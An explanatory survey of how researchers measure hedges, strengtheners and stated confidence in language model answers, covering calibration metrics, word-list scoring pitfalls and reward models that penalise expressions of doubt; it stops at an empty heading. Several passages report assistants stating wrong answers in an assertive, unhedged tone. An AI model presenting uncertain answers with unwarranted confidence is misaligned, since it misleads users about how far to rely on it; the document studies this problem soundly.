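# Measuring hedging, epistemic markers and stated confidence in language model outputs

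## Assertive tone, stated confidence, accuracy and internal uncertainty

When people ask large language models for facts or advice, the answers vary in how sure they sound. Some contain words such as "probably" or "certainly", and some include a percentage, usually because the user asked for one. Many carry no sign of confidence at all. Researchers measure these signals to find out how readers interpret them, how often the answers are right, and whether the signals correspond to anything inside the model. The field is young. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) identified 53 relevant papers, none older than 2022, and 61% of the methods in them used numbers to express confidence.

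Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Tanzania and the model names Dar es Salaam, which is the largest city and the former capital. The right answer is Dodoma. The model could word its mistake in at least three ways:

- "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam."
- "I think it might be Dar es Salaam."
- "Dar es Salaam. I'm 95% sure."

The first version has no marker of confidence, and most people will take it as a confident answer. The second encourages readers to check it, so it probably does less harm, but it doesn't prove that the model was unsure, because the model may start half its answers with "I think". The third contains a number that a researcher can test, but one wrong answer isn't enough to test it. A source that is right 95 times in 100 is still wrong five times, and this could be one of the five. None of the versions shows what the model would have answered if asked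 the same question many times. If half of those answers had been "Dodoma", the model was much less certain than the plain answer or the 95% suggested.

It helps to keep four quantities apart. **Assertiveness** is how sure a text sounds to a reader (some papers call it decisiveness). **Stated confidence** is the number or fixed category that a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. **Accuracy** is how often the answers are right. **Internal uncertainty** is the uncertainty that researchers attribute to the model itself, and they can observe it only through proxies. Any two of these can agree while the others disagree, so four quantities give six questions:

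- Assertiveness and accuracy: are answers that sound sure right more often than answers that sound doubtful?
- Stated confidence and accuracy: of the answers given at 95%, are about 95% right?
- Internal uncertainty and accuracy: do repeated answers vary more on the questions that the model gets wrong?
- Assertiveness and internal uncertainty: does the model hedge on the questions where its answers vary?
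- Stated confidence and internal uncertainty: does the number drop on those questions?
- Assertiveness and stated confidence: does a model that writes "certainly" also give a high number when asked?

The distinction between calibration and faithfulness causes the most confusion. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Faithfulness is how closely the confidence expressed in an answer reflects the model's internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that most existing work looks at calibration.

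*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses a thought experiment to distinguish faithfulness to a model's internal uncertainty from calibration to its accuracy. A model trained on text from conspiracy channels may be very confident in a falsehood it learned there. Calibration requires it to hedge the claim heavily, but the hedge would misreport the model's own confidence. Similarly, a model that learned its geography from old atlases might answer "Dar es Salaam" every time it is asked for Tanzania's capital. Stating that answer without a hedge is faithful but badly calibrated. If a model is instead evenly split between Dar es Salaam and Dodoma and happens to write "It's Dodoma", the answer is correct, but its assertive tone is unfaithful to the model's uncertainty.

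Yona and colleagues also have a practical argument for faithfulness. Calibrated hedging requires a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and a model that can't do this would have to hedge everything equally, which makes the hedges useless. Internal uncertainty, they argue, is in principle always available to the model. But someone who has to act on an answer cares whether it is true, and faithfully reporting high confidence in a false answer leaves that person just as misled. Yona and colleagues partly concede this, agreeing that it makes sense to hedge a claim according to how likely it is to be correct. Faithfulness and calibration test different things, and a careful study reports both. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores faithfulness by comparing tone with internal confidence, scores calibration by comparing internal confidence with accuracy, and then checks whether the two scores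 move together across datasets.

Faithfulness also depends on who is reading. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) raises the possibility that a model uses "perhaps" in its own way, for instance on answers that it gives consistently. Ordinary readers would misunderstand such a model, but someone who had studied its habits could still interpret its markers correctly if those habits were stable across different kinds of task.

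### Hedges, strengtheners and plain statements

An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that signals how committed a speaker is to a claim. Hedges, or weakeners, lower the commitment ("perhaps", "I'm not sure, but"), and strengtheners raise it ("I'm certain", "undoubtedly"). An answer without any marker is a plain statement, such as "It's Nouakchott" when the question is what the capital of Mauritania is. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which is the source of that example, found that people relied on plain statements about as readily as on answers with strengtheners, so an unmarked answer isn't neutral.

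Both classes contain rather different devices. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, drew on the linguistic literature to sort them:

| Type | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Approximator (hedge) | "about", "kind of" | Makes the content of the claim less exact |
| Plausibility shield (hedge) | "I think", "I believe" | Lowers the speaker's commitment to the claim |
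| Booster (strengthener) | "I am certain", "undoubtedly" | Asserts certainty |
| Factive verb (mostly a strengthener) | "know", "realize" | Takes the truth of the claim for granted |
| Evidential marker (either) | "Wikipedia says", "I heard" | Indicates where the information came from |

A hedge need not express doubt. A speaker can be entirely sure that "Dodoma is about 400 kilometres from Dar es Salaam", because the approximator "about" makes the distance vague without lowering the speaker's confidence. Evidential markers can leave the speaker's own view unstated. *You might think about slightly revising the title* (Raphalen, Clavel and Cassell, 2023) gives the example "The doctor wants you to stop smoking", in which the speaker passes on a view without indicating whether they agree with it. Linguists call this an attribution shield.

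Politeness is probably the most common reason people hedge something they know. Raphalen and colleagues studied nearly 60 hours of recordings of 24 American teenagers tutoring each other in algebra. About 8% of the 23,156 clauses contained hedges. The annotators counted "It's actually eight" as a hedge, and also "Oh sorry six b", where an apology softens a correction. A tutor who tells a classmate "that's kind of a wrong answer" has no doubt that the answer is wrong. Hedging also seems to help students. An earlier analysis of the same kind of tutoring found that, in pairs with low rapport, students attempted and solved more problems when their tutors hedged the instructions.

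Ulmer and colleagues review studies in which speakers hedged more with people of higher status, such as a manager or a teacher, and when the topic had serious consequences. A hedge limits the damage if the claim turns out to be wrong. Strengtheners also have social uses, mainly persuasion.

The same words can also be a hedge in one sentence and not in another. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) explains that "I think" is often a hedge in "I think it's a little odd", but may simply introduce an opinion after the question "So what do *you* think?" In speech, stress can distinguish the two uses. In writing, a reader has to rely on context, which a program that searches for the string "I think" doesn't take into account.

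Human hedges still carry information about the speaker's knowledge, mixed with information about the social situation. Paige and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to recall the answers to trivia questions. People expressed more doubt when they reported a weaker feeling of knowing the answer, and a later multiple-choice test on the same questions confirmed that feeling. The audience also influenced hedging in Paige and colleagues' own corpus, in which speakers retold a Roadrunner cartoon. Hedges were most frequent in the first telling and least frequent when the speaker told the story to the same listener again.

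There is decent evidence that the role a model plays affects how much it hedges. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and varied only the roles in the prompt. In different scenarios, the model played an employee who wants to impress the boss, a suspect under interrogation, or a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in either words or numbers, or not at all. When addressing the monarch, they almost always expressed some uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. A large part of the hedging must therefore have come from the role.

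Some of these habits come from how developers build an assistant. They first train a base model on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Given a question, a base model may continue the text with an answer or with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of requests with suitable responses, producing an instruction-tuned model. Preference training usually follows. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers then train the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

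Each training stage can shift the use of markers without changing the model's knowledge. In three of the four instruction datasets that Ulmer and colleagues examined, strengtheners outnumbered weakeners, although many of the markers were neutral or ambiguous. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with strengtheners and gave negative scores to statements with weakeners. A confident tone may therefore reflect what human raters preferred.

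### Proxies for internal uncertainty

Researchers can't observe a model's uncertainty directly, and psychologists face a similar problem with animals. A rat can't report its confidence, so experimenters measure how long it waits for a food reward after making a choice (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). Language model researchers have four main indirect measures.

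**Token probability** is the most direct measure of internal confidence. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, rescale the model's scores for the answer options to sum to one and use the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. For an open question, a researcher can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true". However, a token probability depends on wording as well as fact. For example, the first token of an answer may have a low probability because the answer could begin with "Dar" or "The capital", even if nearly all the likely answers name the same city. Users of many commercial models also cannot see these probabilities.

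**Answer consistency** works with any model that can answer the same question repeatedly. Yona and colleagues collect 20 additional answers and use a second model to check which of them contradict the original. If five do, the confidence is 0.75. But answers to a vague question will vary even if the model has learned all the relevant facts. "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" has one answer for the premiere and others for the national releases, so they left out ambiguous questions like this. The score also depends on how much randomness the sampling settings allow. And a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time, which gives the wrong answer a high confidence score.

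**Semantic entropy** groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups; a higher value means less certainty. It can indicate uncertainty even when the answers are perfectly consistent. Suppose a model is asked where Barack Obama was born and answers "Hawaii" half the time and "Honolulu, Hawaii" the other half. The answers are consistent because they don't contradict each other, but a strict grouping by meaning separates them because one is more specific. The model then looks as uncertain as one that splits its answers evenly between two different countries. Yona and colleagues chose contradiction as their criterion because of cases like this.

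**A probe reading** comes from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. Researchers train a simple linear predictor to tell from these activations whether the answer will be right. If the predictor succeeds on new questions, the activations contain some information about correctness. But the predictor may rely on something simpler, such as the question's topic or difficulty. The information a probe extracts may also have no effect on what the model writes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as a plausible but unsettled hypothesis that models represent whether sentences are true.

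None of the four proxies for internal uncertainty is ground truth. Zhang and colleagues say this explicitly about token probabilities, which are often miscalibrated. The same caution applies to the other three, because there is no independent measure of the model's uncertainty to check them against. When a model outputs "95%" and its token probability is 0.6, the gap is real, but it doesn't show by itself which number better reflects the model's state. A finding that holds up under several proxies with different weaknesses deserves more trust than one that depends on a single proxy.

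### Scoring confidence against accuracy

Accuracy is easier to determine, at least for questions with agreed answers. Researchers mostly use three scores to compare confidence with accuracy. Each requires only a confidence between 0 and 1 for every answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right or wrong.

The **expected calibration error (ECE)** became a standard measure for neural networks with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

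$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Zero is perfect.

The **Brier score** uses no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

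A lower Brier score is better. The score depends on both calibration and separation of right from wrong answers, so a single score can't show which is lacking.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Psychologists call this kind of discrimination metacognitive sensitivity.

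For example, a model might answer 20 questions, ten with a stated confidence of 90% and ten with 60%, and get six right in each group. With one bin per stated value, the 90% bin has a gap of 0.3 and the 60% bin has none. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, a right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81; at 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 5.7 over 20 answers, or 0.285. For AUROC, the 12 right and 8 wrong answers make 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 24 pairs, the wrong answer does in 24, and the other 48 are ties. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, which means the difference between the two stated values carried no information about which answers were right.

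A second model also gets 12 of 20 right. Its stated confidence is 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one. The AUROC is 1 because every right answer has a higher stated confidence than every wrong one. But the eight wrong answers each have a gap of 0.95, so the ECE is about 0.39. A third model also gets 12 right, and its stated confidence is 60% for every answer.

| Model (12 of 20 right in each case) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
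|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers at 90% and ten at 60%, six right in each group | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| Right answers at 99%, wrong answers at 95% | 0.386 | 0.361 | 1 |
| Every answer at 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

A model can excel at calibration and fail at discrimination, or the reverse. The third model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The second has the worst ECE and Brier score in the table, yet a user who knew its habits could accept every answer above 97%, reject the rest and never make a mistake. A user who took its 95% at face value would be badly misled. Which model is preferable depends on whether anyone will examine its track record before relying on it.

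Real results usually lie between these extremes. Steyvers and Peters report that when GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered multiple-choice questions, its confidence separated correct from incorrect answers modestly well (AUROC 0.778) but still exceeded its accuracy.

The scores have quirks that matter when comparing studies. ECE depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins of equal width, the second model's 95% and 99% answers fall in the same bin, and its ECE drops from 0.386 to 0.374 although the model has not changed. Discrimination partly reflects how well the model does on the task. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction from psychology, the M-ratio, which divides a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers by a measure of performance on the task.

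All three scores require answers to be marked right or wrong, so they can't compare stated confidence with a proxy for internal uncertainty. To make that comparison, Zhang and colleagues test separately whether the two signals rise and fall together and whether their values are close. If stated confidence is always 20 points higher than token probability, the signals move together perfectly, but their values aren't close. If both signals sit near 0.95 on every question, their values are close, but neither gives much information about any particular answer.

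## Counting words of certainty and doubt

The easiest way to measure how assertive a text is is to have a program count words such as "perhaps" and "definitely". The method needs no human readers and no access to the model, and anyone who runs the same program on the same text gets the same number. But the number depends heavily on the word list and the matching rules, and it describes only the wording. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) subtract the number of hedging cues from the number of certainty cues and divide by the length of the text. They state that the result approximates how assertive the language reads and does not measure true certainty.

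### Building a lexicon

A lexicon is a list of markers, usually with a label for whether each one expresses certainty or doubt. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built one of 536 terms for *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, a study of how doctors edit notes that an AI system has drafted from a recorded consultation. They merged two existing lists of hedging terms and removed the duplicates, then three reviewers labelled each term independently. By majority vote, 386 terms expressed uncertainty ("likely", "maybe"), 46 expressed certainty ("definitely", "always") and 104 were neutral ("atypical"). Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Given how unevenly the labels were distributed, this implies that any two reviewers agreed on roughly 88% of the terms on average.

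A term can be a poor hedge despite agreement on its label, though. The clinical list includes "or" and "if", and eight of the ten most common substitutions in the study involve one of them. A doctor who changes "may" to "or" has probably rewritten the sentence, and it's hard to say whether the new version sounds more or less sure. There are also 386 uncertainty terms and only 46 certainty terms, so any added text is likely to include more of the former and will tend to look like a move towards uncertainty.

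A much shorter list comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They asked four models to judge 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum and to explain each verdict in a paragraph. Their lexicon has only 12 hedges:

- verbs: "seem" and "appear" in all their forms
- modals: "might", "could", "may"
- adverbs: "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely"
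- explicit doubt: "unclear", "uncertain"

The seven strengtheners are "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely".

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left "reasonable", which was common in the explanations, out of their list of hedges, along with "understandable" and "valid". They read 200 random uses of these words and found no true hedges. About two thirds were assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest attributed reasonableness to a feeling. Counting these words as hedges would have scored firm moral verdicts as doubt. They also dropped "would" and "should", which mostly express hypotheticals and obligations in this material. They based these decisions on moral judgments and warn that they may not suit other kinds of text.

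The next step is to find the markers in the text. A program that looks for the letters "may" will find them in "maybe" and "dismay", so van Nuenen and Sachdeva require a word boundary on both sides. A strong marker can also be part of a weaker one. "Certain" is a strengthener, "almost certain" is weaker, and "not completely certain" is a hedge. One solution is to match the longest phrases first and then skip the words already matched. Ulmer and colleagues instead count every match, then subtract those that belong to another marker (the "possible" in "impossible") and those on a hand-checked list of negated forms. If "certain" turns up 100 times, 30 of them in "almost certain" and 20 in "not certain", 50 plain uses remain.

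To handle negation, van Nuenen and Sachdeva check the three words before a marker and discard the match if they find "not", "no", "never" or a similar word. This correctly discards "not clearly", but it misses the negation in "It is not the case that this is clearly wrong", where the "not" is too far away. It also wrongly discards the strengthener in "It is not hers and clearly never was". Their list of negating words doesn't include "cannot", so if the program compares whole words, it counts "We cannot definitely say" as a sign of confidence.

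The last decision is what to divide the count by. A one-sentence answer with one hedge and a 20-sentence answer with two hedges both count as "contains a hedge", but the share of sentences with a hedge is 100% in the first and at most 10% in the second. In the clinical study, the passages that doctors rewrote contained 6,990 hedging terms in the drafts and 10,381 in the finished notes, an increase of nearly half, and Zhou, Guo and colleagues conclude that editing added hedges. But the rewritten text also grew, from an average of 3.8 words per note section to 5.45. The drafts had about 2.9 hedging terms per 100 words and the finished notes 3.0, so most of the increase came from the added length.

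Some lexicons wrongly include common verbs as markers of confidence. *VisionTrap* (2025), a study of how models handle unanswerable questions about images, counted "is" (2,033 times), "are" (739) and "shows" (142) as confident words, and words such as "suggests" (222), "could" (166) and "likely" (123) as hedges. It concluded that the models often express high certainty. Nearly any English text would give the same result, and even "It is unclear" would add to the confident count. Treating plain statements as confident is sensible, since readers do take them that way, but answers without a marker should be counted as a separate class.

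### A passage scored by hand

Suppose a model that can see an applicant's form writes this reply:

> Your application arrived in May. The rules do not clearly cover late forms, and a colleague wrote, "Maybe we should ask." I think page two is blank. The fee is definitely 40 euros. The office will probably reply by Friday.

The passage has 40 words. The score below follows van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who subtract the number of hedges from the number of strengtheners and report the difference per 100 words. Their lexicon doesn't include "I think", but I count it as a hedge here because many lists do.

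| Expression | Program | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| "May" | Hedge | A month |
| "not clearly" | Nothing | Nothing: a firm claim that the rules are vague |
| "Maybe" | Hedge | The colleague's doubt, not the writer's |
| "I think" | Hedge | Politeness, since the writer can see the blank page |
| "definitely" | Strengthener | Strengthener |
| "probably" | Hedge | Hedge |

The program counts one strengthener and four hedges, for a score of −7.5. The reader finds one of each, for a score of 0, so the program scores a balanced text as very tentative.

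A crude string search, without word boundaries or a negation rule, also gives −7.5, from five hedges (it counts "may" a second time in "Maybe") and two strengtheners. Adding word boundaries improves the score to −5. Adding the negation rule correctly removes "clearly" but returns the score to −7.5, further from the reader's, because the errors had partly cancelled out. Fixing one kind of mistake doesn't guarantee a better total, which is a reason to check any lexicon against hand-scored text from the same source.

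A program could avoid some of these mistakes mechanically, for instance by skipping quotations, but it has no similar way to handle an "I think" used out of politeness. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose not to skip quotations because these were rare in the explanations they studied and made little difference when they checked.

Comparisons are often more reliable than absolute scores. The moral-judgment study compares each explanation with the same model's explanation of the original version of the same dispute, so errors that occur in both cancel out. Its finding that models hedged less when the story was in the third person is therefore more believable than any single score. Comparison doesn't help when two texts differ in genre, because their errors then differ too.

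### Extraction by a language model

A language model can read a sentence in context, so it should be less likely to count the month May, quoted words and some polite phrases as markers of certainty or doubt. Liu and Cohan split each answer into sentences and asked Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to extract each sentence's marker and put it in a standard form. Sentences without a marker formed a separate category. To check the extraction, they annotated 300 samples by hand. Precision, the share of extracted markers that were real, was 0.97. Recall, the share of real markers that the model found, was 1.0.

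These numbers are excellent, but a sample of 300 can't rule out rare misses. Even if all 300 had contained a marker and every marker had been found, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. The material was also easy. The models under test were instructed to answer succinctly and use at most one marker per sentence, and Liu and Cohan discarded sentences with several. A long, unprompted answer that quotes a concession containing a hedge is a harder test.

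*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) had each model extract the markers from its own answers, with GPT-4o-mini as a fallback when the output was unusable. A model that seems to hedge less than another may therefore just be worse at extracting its own hedges. Using the same extractor for all models avoids this problem.

A word list is still easier to audit than an extraction model, because anyone can inspect the list and see why a sentence counted. An extraction model's decisions may also change when its developer updates it. A good list is probably enough for short, formulaic answers, but for free text it is better to use a fixed version of an extraction model and a few hundred hand-checked sentences of the kind under study.

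### Marker counts in nine models from 2023

The best-known count of markers in chatbot answers comes from *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues (a different team from the clinical one). Between June and November 2023, they tested three OpenAI models, three from Meta's LLaMA-2 family and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. The questions were 284 four-option items from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. Each model received each question with 49 prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries across all models. One prompt was the bare question, eight asked for step-by-step reasoning, 24 asked the model to express its certainty, and 16 asked for both.

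The researchers built their lexicon by reading the answers, writing search patterns for the markers they noticed, and checking 100 random matches by hand. After six rounds of this, accuracy was above 90% and the list had 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners. Checking matches reveals false positives but not markers the patterns missed, so the 90% is closer to precision than to recall.

When given only the question, the models used no markers in at least 95% of their answers. The paper's text gives the share of answers with any marker as 5%, while its table gives 0% for the same prompt. The two figures would be compatible if the 0% covered only clear strengtheners and weakeners, because the researchers also had a middle class of "weakened strengtheners", such as "fairly certain". Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share of answers with a marker to 16%, and asking for certainty raised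 it to 65%.

Across the 48 other prompts, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than weakeners, while the smallest LLaMA-2 model and Claude Instant, a lighter version of Claude, used more weakeners. The exact split is not very informative because the prompts directly influenced it. Some asked for "expressions of certainty" and others for "expressions of uncertainty".

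The most frequent strengthener was "I am confident" (4,585 times) and the most frequent weakener was "I'm not sure" (2,338). The patterns handled overlapping phrases reasonably well. "Completely certain" appears 731 times as a strengthener and "not completely certain" 1,114 times as a weakener. A simple search for "completely certain" would have matched both phrases and returned at least 1,114 results.

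Answers with strengtheners, such as "I am certain", were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, on questions where guessing gives 25%. The markers therefore carried some information about accuracy, but answers with strengtheners were still wrong nearly half the time. Both percentages pool nine models of very different ability. If the more accurate models used strengtheners more often, part of the 21-point gap reflects differences between models rather than how well each model's markers track its own accuracy.

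### Hedging in newer models

All nine models are now several generations old, and the newer evidence is patchier. The low rate of unprompted hedging persisted for a while. In a March 2025 test cited by Ulmer and colleagues, the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its answers and never declined to answer.

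Prompted marker use depends on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) gave GPT-4o a few examples of answers with markers and counted the markers in the model's own answers. In English, 96% of its answers contained a moderate or strong marker. In Japanese, 59% of the markers were weakeners. Strengtheners made up 42% of the markers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. The study found that these differences broadly matched what linguists have documented about the languages. A lexicon score from one language therefore can't serve as a baseline for another. The examples encouraged the model to use markers, so these figures are compatible with the low rates of unprompted hedging.

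The result of a count can depend on whether it includes the long chain of thought that reasoning models write before they answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work showing that training models to reason this way produces uncertainty markers and backtracking that are rare in other models. In the study by Parfenova and colleagues, DeepSeek appeared to be the most tentative of five models, but they had left its reasoning text in and acknowledge that this may have lowered its score.

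Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured expressed uncertainty separately in models' reasoning and in their final explanations. It fell by about a third from reasoning to explanation in DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but by only 3% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More hedging didn't mean more careful reasoning. QwQ-32B hedged most, at 3.9 hedges per 100 words, yet only 14% of its reasoning texts contained a serious attempt to test the verdict, compared with 50% of Claude's.

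### Following the counts back through training

These habits must come partly from the text that models learn from. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in news, books, Reddit comments and scientific papers and found large differences between these sources. Markers that were frequent in those collections also tended to be frequent in the answers of commercial models (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53), although nobody outside the companies knows whether the models trained on these particular texts.

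Zhou and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which models start to produce more strengtheners than weakeners. They compared three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models: davinci, a base model; text-davinci-002, which had instruction tuning; and text-davinci-003, which had preference training as well. They also compared LLaMA-2 base models with their chat versions. The base and instruction-tuned models produced more weakeners than strengtheners, while the models with preference training produced more strengtheners. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to its maximum didn't remove the preference for strengtheners.

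This suggests that preference training is the cause, but can't prove it, because developers may also have changed the data, the length of training or the instructions to raters between released models. The LLaMA-2 comparison also doesn't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. A proper test would require training two copies of one model identically except for how the reward treats hedges.

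So Zhou and colleagues examined the reward itself. They took an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, and gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with replies that used 30 common phrasings. The average scores were:

| Reply | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| With a strengthener | 0.82 |
| With a weakener | −1.86 |

A negative reward has no special meaning, because only differences matter. In the usual design, the difference between two scores corresponds to the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

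$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If this formula holds for the averages, the plain statement beats the version with a strengthener about 96% of the time, and that version beats the one with a weakener about 94% of the time.

The reward model scored "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" far lower than "It's Nouakchott", which suggests that it does not favor expressions of certainty. Training on these rewards would make an assistant use fewer markers in general, and especially fewer weakeners. It would mostly make plain statements, with some strengtheners when a user insists on a marker, which is very close to what the nine models did. An assistant can therefore end up sounding overconfident without any reward for confidence, because expressions of doubt are penalized more than expressions of certainty.

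Zhou and colleagues then went one step further back, to four preference datasets that had served to train this reward model. In each pair of texts, one is marked as chosen and the other as rejected:

| Share of texts containing | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weakeners | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Strengtheners and weakeners are both more common among the rejected texts, so there is again no sign of a preference for strengtheners. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners, and texts with weakeners 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. The lower rate for weakeners is the best evidence in these data that raters penalize doubt specifically. The other results would also fit a mild dislike of markers of any kind.

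The differences are small. Raters rejected about 53% of the texts that contained a weakener. The reward model's implied preferences were much more lopsided, but the two tests aren't equivalent, because the replies about capitals differed in little besides the marker, while real texts differ in many ways. Those other differences are the main problem with the corpus counts. A weak model may hedge precisely when it doesn't know the answer, and raters may then reject the answer because it is vague or wrong, which would produce the same counts as a dislike of hedging. One of the four datasets also consists of synthetic pairs, so it may be weak evidence of what people prefer.

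Later work supports the idea that raters contribute. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Zhou and colleagues and a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues as evidence that raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty. It also cites Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that raters notice fewer factual errors in assertive text. This held when the researchers deliberately changed the assertiveness, so the effect isn't only due to confident texts containing subtler mistakes. The finding suggests that raters might also favor confident text because they fail to penalize its errors, even if they don't much dislike doubt.

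### Newer reward models and the penalty on doubt

The cleanest replication keeps the answer fixed and changes only the hedge. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They used four sets of questions and five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model from the earlier study (DeBERTa in the table). They first measured how often each reward model scored a right answer above a wrong one when neither was hedged, then added the hedge to the right answer only.

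| Reward model | Accuracy lost through the hedge (points) | Loss after correction (points) | Accuracy on RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 26.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 79.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 89.4% |

The average loss was 22.6 points. The four newer models do far better than DeBERTa on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, so progress in reward models has not removed the penalty on doubt. These results don't show that the penalty has grown, because DeBERTa was close to guessing on these questions even without hedges and had little accuracy to lose.

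Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, because a right answer is more useful without a hedge, and Fein and colleagues build that into their ideal ranking. But a hedged right answer should still rank above a wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged wrong one. On arithmetic problems, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the hedged right answer above the wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it ranked the hedged one higher in fewer than 1% of cases. AllenAI-Llama-8B did better on one set of trivia questions, where it ranked the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

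The correction in the table changes the reward model's activations. Fein and colleagues took the average difference between the activations for hedged and unhedged answers as a direction, and removed that direction before the model calculated its reward. This almost eliminated the penalty, while average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%.

The two answers in each pair differ only in their opening words, so this experiment shows that adding those words causes the reward to drop. However, it used only one hedge, which makes the answer seven words longer. The newer reward models also tend to give lower scores to long-winded answers, so a neutral opening of the same length would have been a useful control. My guess is that length explains little of a 20-point drop, but this experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of hedging.

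Fein and colleagues didn't test verbal strengtheners, so there is less support for the other half of the 2024 finding, that expressing certainty doesn't increase the reward. Ulmer and colleagues describe some evidence against it, a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues that found a reward model biased towards high-certainty responses. Reward models may penalise "I'm certain" as padding and still reward a high confidence score.

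None of this shows how much the penalty changes assistants trained with such reward models, and Fein and colleagues say they didn't examine that. But at least one training method penalizes hedges deliberately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a way to train models to write image captions, using a reward that depends partly on a count of hedges. A pattern search looks for words such as "possibly", "might" and "appears". Each caption can contain a certain number of hedges without penalty, and longer captions can contain more. Every hedge beyond that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by almost 40%. The penalty is reasonable, because a model could otherwise avoid errors by hedging everything. But the search makes the same mistakes as any other lexicon. It would count "appears" in "A dog appears in the doorway" as a hedge, although the sentence expresses no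 doubt, and a caption already at its limit would lose reward for including it.

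## How assertive readers and automatic scorers judge a text to be

A word list gives "I think" the same weight every time it occurs, but people don't all read it the same way. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of a chatbot's answers and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. When the answer began "I think it's", 11 relied on it and 14 didn't. To measure how sure a text sounds, researchers need ratings from many readers, or an automatic scorer checked against such ratings.

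### The range of probabilities behind a phrase

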